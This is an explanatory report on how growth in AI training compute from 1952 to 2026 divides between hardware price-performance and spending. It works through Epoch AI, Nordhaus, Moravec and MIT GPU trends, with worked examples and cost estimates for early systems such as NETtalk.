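# Hardware progress and spending as sources of growth in AI training compute, 1952 to 2026

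## How growth in training compute is divided between hardware and spending

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in an AI model's final training run, which produces the finished version. Since 2010 it has grown about 4.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Increases from one model to the next can be much larger. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 160 times as much computation as GPT-2 had fifteen months earlier. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

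Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Researchers can estimate a model's training compute by counting the operations or by working from the hardware's speed and running time. OpenAI used both methods in a 2018 analysis that covered AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Counting the operations for 1.2 million images, each shown to the network 90 times, gives about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Two graphics processors (GPUs) running for five to six days at an assumed third of their rated speed would perform about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The two methods do not always agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

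Growth rates come in several units. The growth factor is the number a quantity is multiplied by each year. The doubling time, in years, is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of that factor. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so OOMs a year are the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. Epoch AI's online dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives the growth in training compute for frontier language models (those among the largest by compute when they came out) as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM a year.

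### The identity and the shares

The compute in a run equals the money spent on it times the number of operations that each dollar buys:

training compute (FLOP) = spending on the run ($) × operations per dollar (FLOP/$)

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses this relation in reverse, dividing a model's compute by operations per dollar to estimate the cost of its training run. Operations per dollar is the product of price-performance (the chip's peak speed divided by its price), utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the chip reaches in practice) and working life (the time the chip works before its owner replaces it). Epoch AI assumed 35% utilisation and a two-year working life for every model. With both constant, operations per dollar grows exactly as fast as price-performance, so growth in price-performance can represent hardware's contribution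 to growth in compute.

Epoch AI found that utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 large models with usable figures. This would account for about 7% of the growth in compute, with an interval that extends down to zero. A two-way split between hardware and spending has no separate term for this gain, so it is included in the remainder attributed to spending. Price-performance is normally expressed in constant dollars, and when it is, spending must be adjusted for inflation too.

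In a hypothetical example, a developer pays $10 million to train a model with 10^25 FLOP on hardware that yields 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A year later, it trains a successor with four times the compute. Price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.4, so the successor's 4 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $28.6 million at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Spending has grown by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9.

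The increase in compute cannot be divided cleanly between hardware and spending by comparing their percentage increases. Compute rose by 300%, price-performance by 40% and spending by about 186%, but 40 and 186 add up to only 226. The other 74 points arise because the better hardware applies to the extra spending as well as to the original $10 million, and there is no natural way to assign them to either hardware or spending. The problem grows over longer periods. After five years at the same rates, compute is 1,024 times its starting level and price-performance about 5.4 times. Better hardware on an unchanged budget would have delivered 13% of the increase in compute over the first year but less than 0.5% of the increase over five years, even though the yearly rates stayed the same.

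Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. In the example ln 4 (1.386) is the sum of ln 1.4 (0.336) and ln 2.86 (1.050), with nothing left over. The shares follow:

hardware share = ln(growth factor of price-performance) ÷ ln(growth factor of compute)

spending share = 1 − hardware share

By this method, hardware accounts for about 24% of the growth and spending for about 76%, whether the period is one year or five. Epoch AI calculates shares the same way when it divides growth in the compute of the largest training runs among chip speed, number of chips and duration.

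| Invented example | Growth a year | OOM a year | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.0 times | 0.602 | 6 months | 100% |
| Price-performance | 1.4 times | 0.146 | 2.1 years | 24% |
| Spending | 2.9 times | 0.456 | 8 months | 76% |

If the developer had kept its budget at $10 million, its compute would have doubled every 2.1 years (24.7 months) instead of every 6 months. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though transistor counts and price-performance are different quantities. Doubling times do not add up the way OOMs do, but their ratio gives the hardware share, which is 6 months divided by 24.7 months, or 24%.

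With real data, the accuracy of the subtraction depends on how well the two trends match. Epoch AI's 2023 cost study subtracted 0.12 OOM a year for GPU price-performance from a compute trend of 0.7 OOM a year, which gave spending growth of 0.58 OOM a year. Fitting a line to the estimated costs of individual models gave 0.51. The compute trend came from 98 systems and the cost trend from 124, and a difference of that kind is enough to change the result. Over ten years, the gap of 0.07 OOM a year compounds to a factor of five.

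### More chips, longer runs

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips at once or by using the same chips for longer, and both cost money. Epoch AI's cost formula multiplies the number of chips by the price of each and by the fraction of a chip's working life that the run takes up, so using 2,000 chips for one month costs the same as using 1,000 chips for two months. Renting them by the hour also costs the same either way.

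A longer training run costs more even when the developer already owns the machine, because it uses up more of an asset that could have done other work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses this point to reconcile two growth rates. The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025, while an earlier study had found that the full cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Part of the gap exists because training runs became about 1.4 times longer each year, so each run accounted for more of its machine's cost. The rest comes from the pay of research staff. Salaries buy no operations, so a cost series that includes them does not fit the identity exactly.

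Training one model on ten thousand chips also takes more than money. In the most common arrangement, each chip processes part of a batch of training examples, and the chips then combine their results before the model is updated. Using more chips requires larger batches, and beyond some size a larger batch adds little benefit. The chips must also exchange results quickly, or they sit idle. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI attributed the growth of the preceding years primarily to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Larger batches and faster connections between chips had increased the number of chips that could usefully train one model.

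The two-way split counts all of this as spending. If engineers work out how to train on 10,000 chips where 1,000 had been the practical maximum, and the developer then buys the 10,000, the change appears as a tenfold increase in spending and no technical advance. Spending could therefore account for a large share of growth even if the money was available before developers knew how to use it.

### One run, one company and the world's chips

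The identity above applies to a single training run, but published growth rates often describe all the computing capacity that one company uses or the world's stock of AI chips. These quantities can grow at different speeds.

AI companies use only part of their computing capacity for final training runs. The rest goes to experiments and to inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of documents shown to investors, that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. It also estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large language model OpenAI released in early 2025, used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends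 gives about $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate is less than a fifth of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending.

Analysts compare capacity across different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100 at its rated peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a 17-fold increase in two years. Research and development, which includes training runs, took a smaller share of that capacity in 2025 than in 2024, so its compute grew more slowly than the total. OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity, so its compute appears as cloud fees in its own accounts and as capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets) in the accounts of the companies that built the data centres.

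The world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's capacity quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI could grow faster than the stock because it used only about 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of that year, but its share cannot rise forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the whole double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. From then on, their growth has to stay close to that of the stock. Similarly, the compute used in a single training run can grow faster than a company's total capacity only if the run uses a larger share of the machines or lasts longer.

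The logarithmic formula also works for these levels, since they multiply. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow 2.25 times a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it 1.5 times. Together these give that company growth of about 3.4 times a year, and the stock accounts for two thirds of it in logarithms. Dean derived the 2.25 from yearly growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency and 1.65 times in chip production. The forecast measures physical output, whereas the identity uses dollars.

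Sales of new chips are easy to confuse with the stock of chips. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Those sales add to the stock, so even if they stopped growing, the stock would still rise as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones.

### Causes and algorithms

A hardware share of 24% does not mean that compute would have grown 24% less, on any scale, if chips had stopped improving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes price-performance as determining how much computation a given investment buys, and the split likewise treats investment as given. But developers set their budgets partly based on what the money will buy, so spending might also have changed if chips had stopped improving.

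In the invented example, the developer might have raised its budget by a factor of 1.4 because hardware had become 1.4 times better value, and the rest of the way for other reasons. Better hardware would then have caused compute to grow by a factor of 1.96, which is 49% of the growth in logarithms and twice the accounting share. Alternatively, the developer might have settled on 4 × 10^25 FLOP in advance and been willing to pay whatever it cost. Better hardware would then have caused none of the growth and only saved the developer about $11 million. The accounting shares are the same in both cases. Spending may also improve hardware, since revenue from chips funds the design of later ones.

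*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much a profit-maximising company should spend on training as hardware and algorithms improve. It compares the result with observed rates, in which compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, hardware efficiency by 1.37 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Under most of the paper's assumptions about demand, compute has grown faster than profit-maximising companies would choose. The observed and profit-maximising rates agree only near the most generous assumptions, where each improvement in models raises what customers will pay by almost as much as the last. If the model is roughly right, cheaper computation can explain the growth of budgets only under such assumptions. Otherwise something else has pushed budgets up, and expectations about future markets seem to me an obvious candidate.

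The split also leaves out better algorithms. A FLOP count treats all operations alike, so a training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the operations adds nothing to measured compute and may well reduce it. Some forecasters therefore use a wider quantity, effective compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when AI might become transformative, calculated it from the cost of compute, the spending on it and algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI explains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the yearly fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance, and treats what remains as algorithmic progress.

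Counting algorithmic progress as a source of growth lowers the shares of hardware and spending, even if chips improve at the same rate as before. If algorithmic efficiency in the invented example also improves by a factor of 3 each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 each year, and hardware accounts for about 14% of that growth.

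## How fast computing hardware has improved, by different measures

In the invented example, price-performance improved by a factor of 1.4 a year. Published rates for real AI chips range from about 1.3 to 2.4 a year, partly because some measure chip speed and others measure performance per dollar. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, hardware accounts for about 16% of the growth at a rate of 1.3 and 54% at a rate of 2.4.

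### Transistors per chip

Moore's law began as an extrapolation of how many components manufacturers could put on one chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number had roughly doubled every year. He projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He was describing chips of the size at which each component costs least to make, which he called "complexity for minimum component costs", as quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*.

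The annual doubling held for the ten years, but Moore (1975) expected it to slow. Part of the growth had come from clever circuit design, which he estimated could increase the density of components by at most another factor of four. He thought the number of components might double every two years by the end of the decade. Doubling every two years is growth of 1.41 times a year, or 32-fold over ten years, compared with about 1,000-fold for annual doubling.

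A chip's speed depends on how quickly its transistors switch and what designers do with them, as well as on how many it has. For a long time, transistor counts and speed rose together. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law*. In his 1975 text, as quoted by WikiChip, he still treated complexity, cost per function and system performance as separate things.

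A transistor count also does not measure price. If a chip has twice as many transistors but costs twice as much, a dollar buys the same number of transistors as before. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law defines it as the count doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". That condition roughly held for most of the history of computing, but it does not hold for recent AI chips.

### The cost of a computation since 1945

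In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus measured cost and performance directly, using data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of speed is that of a person working by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The cost of a computation includes operating costs and the machine's price, which he spread over its life assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

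No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. He used addition times for the earliest devices, a formula combining speed and memory for those built between the Second World War and the 1970s, and standard test programs after that. Chaining can introduce an error that grows over decades, so a colleague checked the index by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. In this test, the computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, which is close to the chained index's estimate of 410 billion.

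The cost of computation barely fell before the Second World War. It began to fall faster in about 1944, and the rate has since varied a great deal from decade to decade. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, which must be converted to compare them with the growth factors used elsewhere. A logarithmic fall in cost of 45.1% a year means that operations per dollar grow by a factor of e^0.451, or 1.57, each year.

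| Period | Logarithmic fall in cost a year | Growth in operations per dollar a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.57 times | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.53 times | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.44 times | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 1.24 times | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 2.10 times | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.84 times | 1.1 years |

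Over longer periods, the logarithmic fall in the cost of computing was 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year afterwards, so computing per dollar doubled every 1.9 and 1.1 years respectively. The later rate is slightly faster than the tenfold improvement every four years that AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* derives for the 1980s and 1990s from a 2001 version of the data. Nordhaus could not explain the slow progress in the 1970s.

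These rates do not follow Moore's law closely. Costs were already falling fast twenty years before Moore's first forecast, and from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18% a year faster than the law implies. Nordhaus took Moore's revised forecast to be a doubling every 18 months, but the 1975 text gives two years, so the gap would presumably be wider against the two-year version.

The rate of improvement also depends on whether one measures the price of computers or the cost of computation. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell by 18.7% a year, after inflation, from 1969 to 2004. Nordhaus's cost of computation fell by 50.7% a year over almost the same period. One reason for the gap is that the official index relied on component prices and did not test performance. Another is that much of a computer's price pays for things that do no computing. In late 2005 an Intel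 processor cost $218 and the Dell machine built around it cost $809. The difference paid for disk drives, software, assembly and the case.

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, studied later years, taking account of new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, then more slowly.

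### Peak speed per chip

By the mid-2010s, AI developers were training on GPUs instead of ordinary processors. The most complete record of these chips comes from a group at MIT. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to the specifications of 102 GPU models released between 2007 and 2025. Peak speed grew by 62.3% a year in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), doubling every 1.43 years, and by 51.4% a year in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), doubling every 1.67 years. Both rates are faster than Moore's law.

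Much of the gain came from designing chips for AI. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step. They perform the operations that dominate AI training far faster than general-purpose units do. Nvidia also cut back on circuits that AI developers rarely need. Its B300 chip of 2025 has very few circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which leaves room for more of the other kinds.

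Nvidia calculates peak speed at a clock rate that the chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. The arithmetic units also have to wait for data, and the speed at which a GPU reads its main memory grew by only 22.6% a year, doubling about every 3.4 years. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory may therefore run below its peak speed, which appears in the identity as lower utilisation.

### Number formats

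A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 possible patterns, 8 bits allow 256, and 4 bits allow 16, so numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise. Circuits for 16-bit arithmetic take up less of the chip than circuits for 32-bit arithmetic, so more of them fit. Each number also needs half the memory, so the chip can move twice as many in the same time. Halving the number of bits therefore usually doubles the rated speed.

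FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip performs each second, regardless of their width in bits. The same chip might perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, so comparing an old chip's 16-bit rating with a new chip's 8-bit rating counts the change of format as an improvement in hardware.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a comparison of this kind. In the version Nvidia presented in 2024, AI performance rose about 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. That is 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years. But the first figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 4-bit, which accounts for a factor of about four. The second figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that makes the chip up to twice as fast when at least half of the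 numbers are zero in a set pattern. Without these two effects, the increase is about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

The gain from using narrower numbers is limited. Going from 32 bits to 1 bit, the minimum, takes five halvings, worth a factor of 32 altogether. Accuracy is likely to set a limit sooner. Fitting a model's numbers into a few bits takes extra computation and loses information, and a method that works for one kind of data may not work for another. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that recent rates of progress will continue, partly because so much of the improvement came from steps such as narrowing the numbers.

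Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study's 16-bit trend uses 32-bit speeds for older chips. The trend therefore includes the gain from moving to the narrower format, which helps explain why it rises faster than the 32-bit trend.

### What a dollar buys

Growth in speed per chip overstates growth in what a fixed budget buys, because the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years. Divided by price, 16-bit speed grew by 40.8% a year and 32-bit speed by 31.3%. This lengthens the doubling time from 1.43 to about 2.0 years for 16-bit speed, and from 1.67 to about 2.5 years for 32-bit speed.

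Rising prices offset even more of the gain in speed at the top of the range. The 16-bit speed of the best GPU released each year grew by 68.7% and its price by 22.7%, so speed per dollar grew by about 37%. A developer who always bought the fastest model would have seen speed per chip grow faster than it did across the whole range, but speed per dollar would have grown more slowly.

These prices are uncertain. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its largest chips, big customers negotiate their own, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found no usable price for about a third of the chip models. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, so the improvement would be somewhat larger in constant dollars.

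For several years, the usual growth estimate was even lower. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that GPU speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, and Our World in Data's *Scaling up* still cited their result in January 2025. That doubling time implies growth of 1.32 times, or 0.12 OOM, a year, the same rate that Epoch AI subtracted from the growth in compute in its 2023 cost study. Later Epoch AI work on AI hardware found that speed per dollar grew 30% a year in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The MIT group found almost exactly the same rate for 32-bit arithmetic.

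The 16-bit figures differ, 30% against 41%, because the two groups selected and grouped chips differently. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices, many of them seldom used for AI, and tracked the speed of Tensor Cores separately from that of general-purpose units. The MIT group covered only Nvidia's data-centre models and combined both kinds of unit in one trend, on the grounds that they compete for the same space on the chip. The combined trend seems the better guide to training compute, because developers switched to Tensor Cores when they became available.

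All of these trends give each model of chip the same weight, however many units the maker sold. In 2026, Epoch AI instead added up the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, across 24 types, and divided each total by the money spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. It measured performance as operations per second times the width of each number in bits, so a chip that runs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones scores the same at either width.

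On this measure, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. A dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more performance on average than a dollar spent in 2024.

The pattern follows the generations of Nvidia's chips. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70% of the spending went on H100s and the related H200s, whose price had fallen only slightly since early 2023. By the last quarter of 2025, almost 80% went on the GB200 and GB300, which belong to the next generation, Blackwell. In 2025, a GB200 delivered about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a GB300 about 2.3 times as much.

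The 49% figure is a loose estimate of any lasting trend because the three years of data include only one change of generation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the jump came late.

The comparison also depends on what the prices include. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, but values Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the Google and Amazon chips than the series assumes. The prices also cover only the chip. For an earlier series, Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, which included the cost of the surrounding hardware. If servers and networks get cheaper more slowly than chips do, a developer gets less computing for its whole budget than the chip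 prices suggest, much as buyers of Nordhaus's $809 computer did.

### Two chips, nine years apart

Nvidia released the P100 in 2016 and began selling the GB300 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. Over those nine years, performance grew by a factor of 1.80 a year, doubling every 14 months. Because the price also grew by a factor of 1.21 a year, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, doubling every 21 months.

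Counting only 16-bit operations gives a slower rate. The P100 performs 19 trillion of them a second. The B300, from the same generation as the GB300, performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which implies about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, since the 16-bit rate is usually half the 8-bit rate. That is 118 times the P100's speed, or about 21 times its speed per dollar at Epoch AI's price ratio. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, doubling every two years, which matches the MIT group's trend for 16-bit speed.

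The difference seems to come from 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, whereas halving the bit width usually doubles the speed. Multiplying speed by bit width cancels the advantage of a narrower format only when each halving of the width exactly doubles the speed. On the B300 the product is 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits, and only the 4-bit figure is anywhere near 200 times the P100's. A developer training at 8 or 16 bits would not get that extra performance. GB300s accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, so the 49% rate probably somewhat overstates how much hardware improved for training at those widths.

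The opposite error is also possible. If a developer moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, each dollar buys about twice as many operations, but a measure that multiplies operations by bit width shows no change. The two-way split would then attribute the doubling to spending.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Source and period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
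| Transistors per chip | Moore, forecast made in 1975 | 1.41 times | 2 years |
| Operations per dollar, all computers | Nordhaus, 1945–1980 | 1.45 times | 1.9 years |
| Operations per dollar, all computers | Nordhaus, 1980–2006 | 1.90 times | 1.1 years |
| Peak speed per chip, mixed formats | Huang's law, 2016–2024 | 2.38 times | 0.8 years |
| Peak 16-bit speed per GPU | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 1.62 times | 1.43 years |
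| Peak 32-bit speed per GPU | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 1.51 times | 1.67 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 1.41 times | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 1.31 times | 2.5 years |
| GPU speed per dollar | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, published 2022 | 1.32 times | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

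To divide each period's growth in training compute between hardware and spending, this report uses price-performance as the hardware rate wherever a series exists. Using speed per chip instead would count gains that developers paid for through higher prices as hardware progress, and so understate spending's share. The rates come from Nordhaus's series for the decades up to 2006, GPU trends for the years after that, and Epoch AI's series since 2023. Moore's law is only a benchmark for the pace. It happens to be close to several of the price-performance rates, but it was well above the actual improvement per dollar from 1975 to 1985 and well below it in the following decade.

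## 1952 to 2010: growth close to Moore's law

Between 1952 and 2010, the training compute of well-known machine-learning systems rose from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP to 2 × 10^14 FLOP, nearly ten orders of magnitude. It grew by a factor of about 1.48 a year on average, doubling every 21 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. A developer with a fixed budget could have roughly kept up that pace by buying newer machines. This suggests that the growth came from better hardware alone, but the evidence is not conclusive because the two studies behind the trend did not measure spending.

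### The two studies

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. A system normally had to have an explicit learning component, present experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major gain in performance or use in a notable setting. Where a paper did not report training compute, the researchers estimated it with the two methods OpenAI had applied to AlexNet. They counted only the final training run because papers often leave out earlier trial runs.

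They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date, leaving out five systems that used very little compute for their time. For the 19 systems before 2010, the line gives a doubling time of 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.3 months. The interval comes from refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, with each compute estimate multiplied by a random factor between one half and two.

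The data cover only 19 systems over 58 years, so the doubling time changes slightly with the choice of systems. Extending the period to 2011 adds seven systems and shortens the doubling time to 19.6 months. Using only the ten systems that set a new record for compute gives 19.9 months. The paper's abstract rounds the doubling time to 20 months, while its conclusion gives 18. Sevilla and colleagues expect that a larger dataset would give a slightly longer doubling time, because little-cited, low-compute work is easier to find from recent years than from the early decades.

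OpenAI had reached a similar result in November 2019, in an addendum to its *AI and compute* (2018). The addendum extended the analysis back to 1959 with about ten older systems, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. Sevilla and colleagues also found that growth accelerated sharply, with compute doubling about every six months from 2010.

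Many early papers omitted details of the computers they used, so OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude of their training compute right. For later systems, it aimed to be within a factor of two or three. Tenfold errors change the estimated doubling time less over five decades than they would over five years. If OpenAI's estimate were ten times too high for 1959 and ten times too low for 2012, the true doubling time between those years would be about 19 months instead of 24. If both errors were reversed, it would be 32 months.

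The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Sevilla and colleagues drew partly on earlier datasets, and both groups looked for famous systems, so the two studies probably relied on many of the same papers.

### Hardware's share of the growth

The hardware share is the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of hardware. If hardware doubled every 24 months, in line with Moore's law, the share is 21.3 ÷ 24, or 89%. The interval for the compute doubling time is 17.0 to 29.3 months, which gives a share between 71% and 122%.

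If hardware progress accounted for 89% of the growth in training compute, spending per run would have grown modestly, by about 4.5% a year in real terms, or 13-fold over the 58 years. The interval includes very different spending trends. Spending per run would have risen nearly 4,000-fold if the share were 71%, and fallen to about a 38th of its starting level if it were 122%.

A hardware share above 100% means that better hardware on an unchanged budget would have produced more growth than occurred. Spending must therefore have fallen, so its share is negative.

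Moore's law describes transistors, but two series measure computing per dollar directly. The roboticist Hans Moravec tracked the speed of 150 computers, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), relative to their cost. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reported a millionfold improvement from 1940 to 1980, or a doubling every two years, followed by doubling times of 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Applying the 12-month rate to all of the 1990s gives an average doubling time of about 19.5 months from 1952 to 1997. Nordhaus's cost series, which improved faster after 1980 than before, gives an average of about 16.6 months from 1952 to 2006.

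| Hardware series | Doubling time | Hardware share | Share across the interval for compute | Implied change in real spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 24 months | 89% | 71% to 122% | +4.5% a year |
| Moravec, 1952–1997 | 19.5 months | 109% | 87% to 150% | −3.5% a year |
| Nordhaus, 1952–2006 | 16.6 months | 128% | 102% to 176% | −10% a year |

Based on Nordhaus's figures, hardware progress accounts for slightly more than 100% of the growth in training compute, even with the fastest compute trend in the period. With OpenAI's two-year doubling time, the share would be over 140%.

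Most of the implied fall in spending comes after 1980. By Nordhaus's estimate, computation per dollar doubled every 22.5 months before then, close to the rate at which training compute grew, so spending per run would have stayed almost level. After 1980, the cost of a computation halved about every 13 months. If training compute kept growing at its earlier pace, spending per run must have fallen by more than a fifth each year. Nineteen systems are too few to show whether training compute kept that pace.

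Nordhaus's rate may also be too fast for AI research, because AI laboratories often worked with old equipment. A laboratory that keeps a computer for ten years gets none of the improvement in newer machines during that time.

### What the machines cost

Neither OpenAI nor Sevilla and colleagues give a dollar cost for any training run from before 2010, including those of the perceptron and later systems such as NETtalk, TD-Gammon and LeNet-5. The best substitute is to combine researchers' descriptions of their machines with the prices of such machines at the time.

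NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English text, is documented well enough for a rough calculation of its training compute. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes a network with 18,629 adjustable weights that took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. One of the training texts was 1,024 words of a child's speech, written out phonetically. After 50 passes through it, the network chose the right sound 95% of the time.

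OpenAI's method counts six operations per weight for each training example, or about 112,000 per letter here. If a word averages five characters including the space, 50 passes cover about 256,000 letters and take about 2.9 × 10^10 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues' fitted line gives almost the same figure for 1987, about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP.

The running time supports the estimate. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained on a VAX 11/780, a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer. It processed about two letters a second with a network of 10,000 weights, or about 120,000 operations a second. At that speed, the 50 passes would take 2.8 days. According to the paper, training a network with a seven-letter window took "a few days".

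Moravec puts the price of a Vax in the early 1980s at about $100,000. Spread over two years, the working life that Epoch AI assumed in its cost study, that price would come to about $380 for 2.8 days of use. A longer working life would lower this figure, which leaves out electricity, maintenance and the researchers' time.

There is less evidence for other systems. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1958, which learned how to score board positions, ran on an IBM 704, one of the largest computers of its day. Moravec compares the cost of such machines with that of 1990s supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, learned by playing against itself on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, according to Tech Monitor. The final version played 1.5 million games in training. Moravec puts the price of a typical mid-1980s workstation at about $10,000, though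 that figure is for a different make.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, describes the money available for an AI computer as falling as fast as computing power per dollar rose. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade, all of which provided about 1 MIPS. The machines became much faster only in the 1990s, when the price had settled at a few thousand dollars.

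If machines stayed at 1 MIPS for thirty years, faster hardware cannot explain growth in training compute by a factor of 100,000, but longer training runs could. The cost of a run also differs from the machine's price, because it depends on how much of the machine's working life the run takes up.

The table below gives estimates of that cost for a training run whose compute falls on Sevilla and colleagues' fitted line. The estimates use Moravec's round prices and assume that every machine had a two-year working life and performed as many useful operations per instruction as the VAX did with NETtalk. The 1997 estimate uses $3,000 as the price of a personal computer. Costs are not adjusted for inflation.

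| Year | Compute on the fitted line | Typical machine for AI research | Running time | Machine cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4.8 × 10^6 FLOP | $10 million, 1 MIPS | 40 seconds | $6 |
| 1975 | 2.4 × 10^8 FLOP | $1 million, 1 MIPS | 33 minutes | $32 |
| 1982 | 3.7 × 10^9 FLOP | $100,000, 1 MIPS | 8.5 hours | $48 |
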